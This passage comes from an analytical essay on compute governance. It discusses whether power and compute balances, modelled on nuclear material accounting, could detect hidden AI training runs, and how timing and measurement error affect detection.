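In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93–267%. With that increase, the hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.9 to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a balance could detect it with a total error as high as 0.6–1.1% instead of 0.3%.

But the method looks for a run that dominates the site. In the simulation, the main workload uses 90% of the peak power, and small training jobs, each using a little over 1%, run in the background even when nobody is hiding anything. A skimmed run of 1% would look like one of these background jobs. Network taps, which monitor data passing between chips, might distinguish it, but Kimpson and colleagues mention them without saying how accurate they are.

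### Does the answer come too late?

Stolen plutonium still exists when the material balance closes, and its owner may recover it, but computing operations can't be recovered once chips have performed them. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about reporting, since a provider knows the exact total only when training ends, which is "too late for preventive governance". They recommend that providers notify regulators in the two weeks before training begins.

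The objection is partly right. No one can undo computing operations, but their results are stored in the model's parameters. An unfinished model is usually worth much less than a finished one, so stopping a run halfway still limits what the developer gains. After training, a government can forbid the model's release or order the developer to delete it. These measures are weaker than recovering plutonium, because deleting one copy does not prove that there are no others.

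A slow run also gives the inspector time. Suppose the total error is 0.3% and stays the same all year, as it would if the meters kept their calibration. A steady skim of 1% is as visible in January's balance as in the annual one, so the inspector has a 95% chance of detecting it when the run is a twelfth complete. If the error instead changed every month and averaged out to 0.3% only by December, the chance in January would be 24%. Persistent errors are harder to reduce, but once they are small enough they don't delay detection.

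A fast run is difficult to catch in time. If the operator used the whole cluster for four days, a monthly balance would probably detect it, but possibly weeks after the model was finished. To stop such a run, inspectors would need monitoring that works within hours, or a rule that large jobs need approval before they start.
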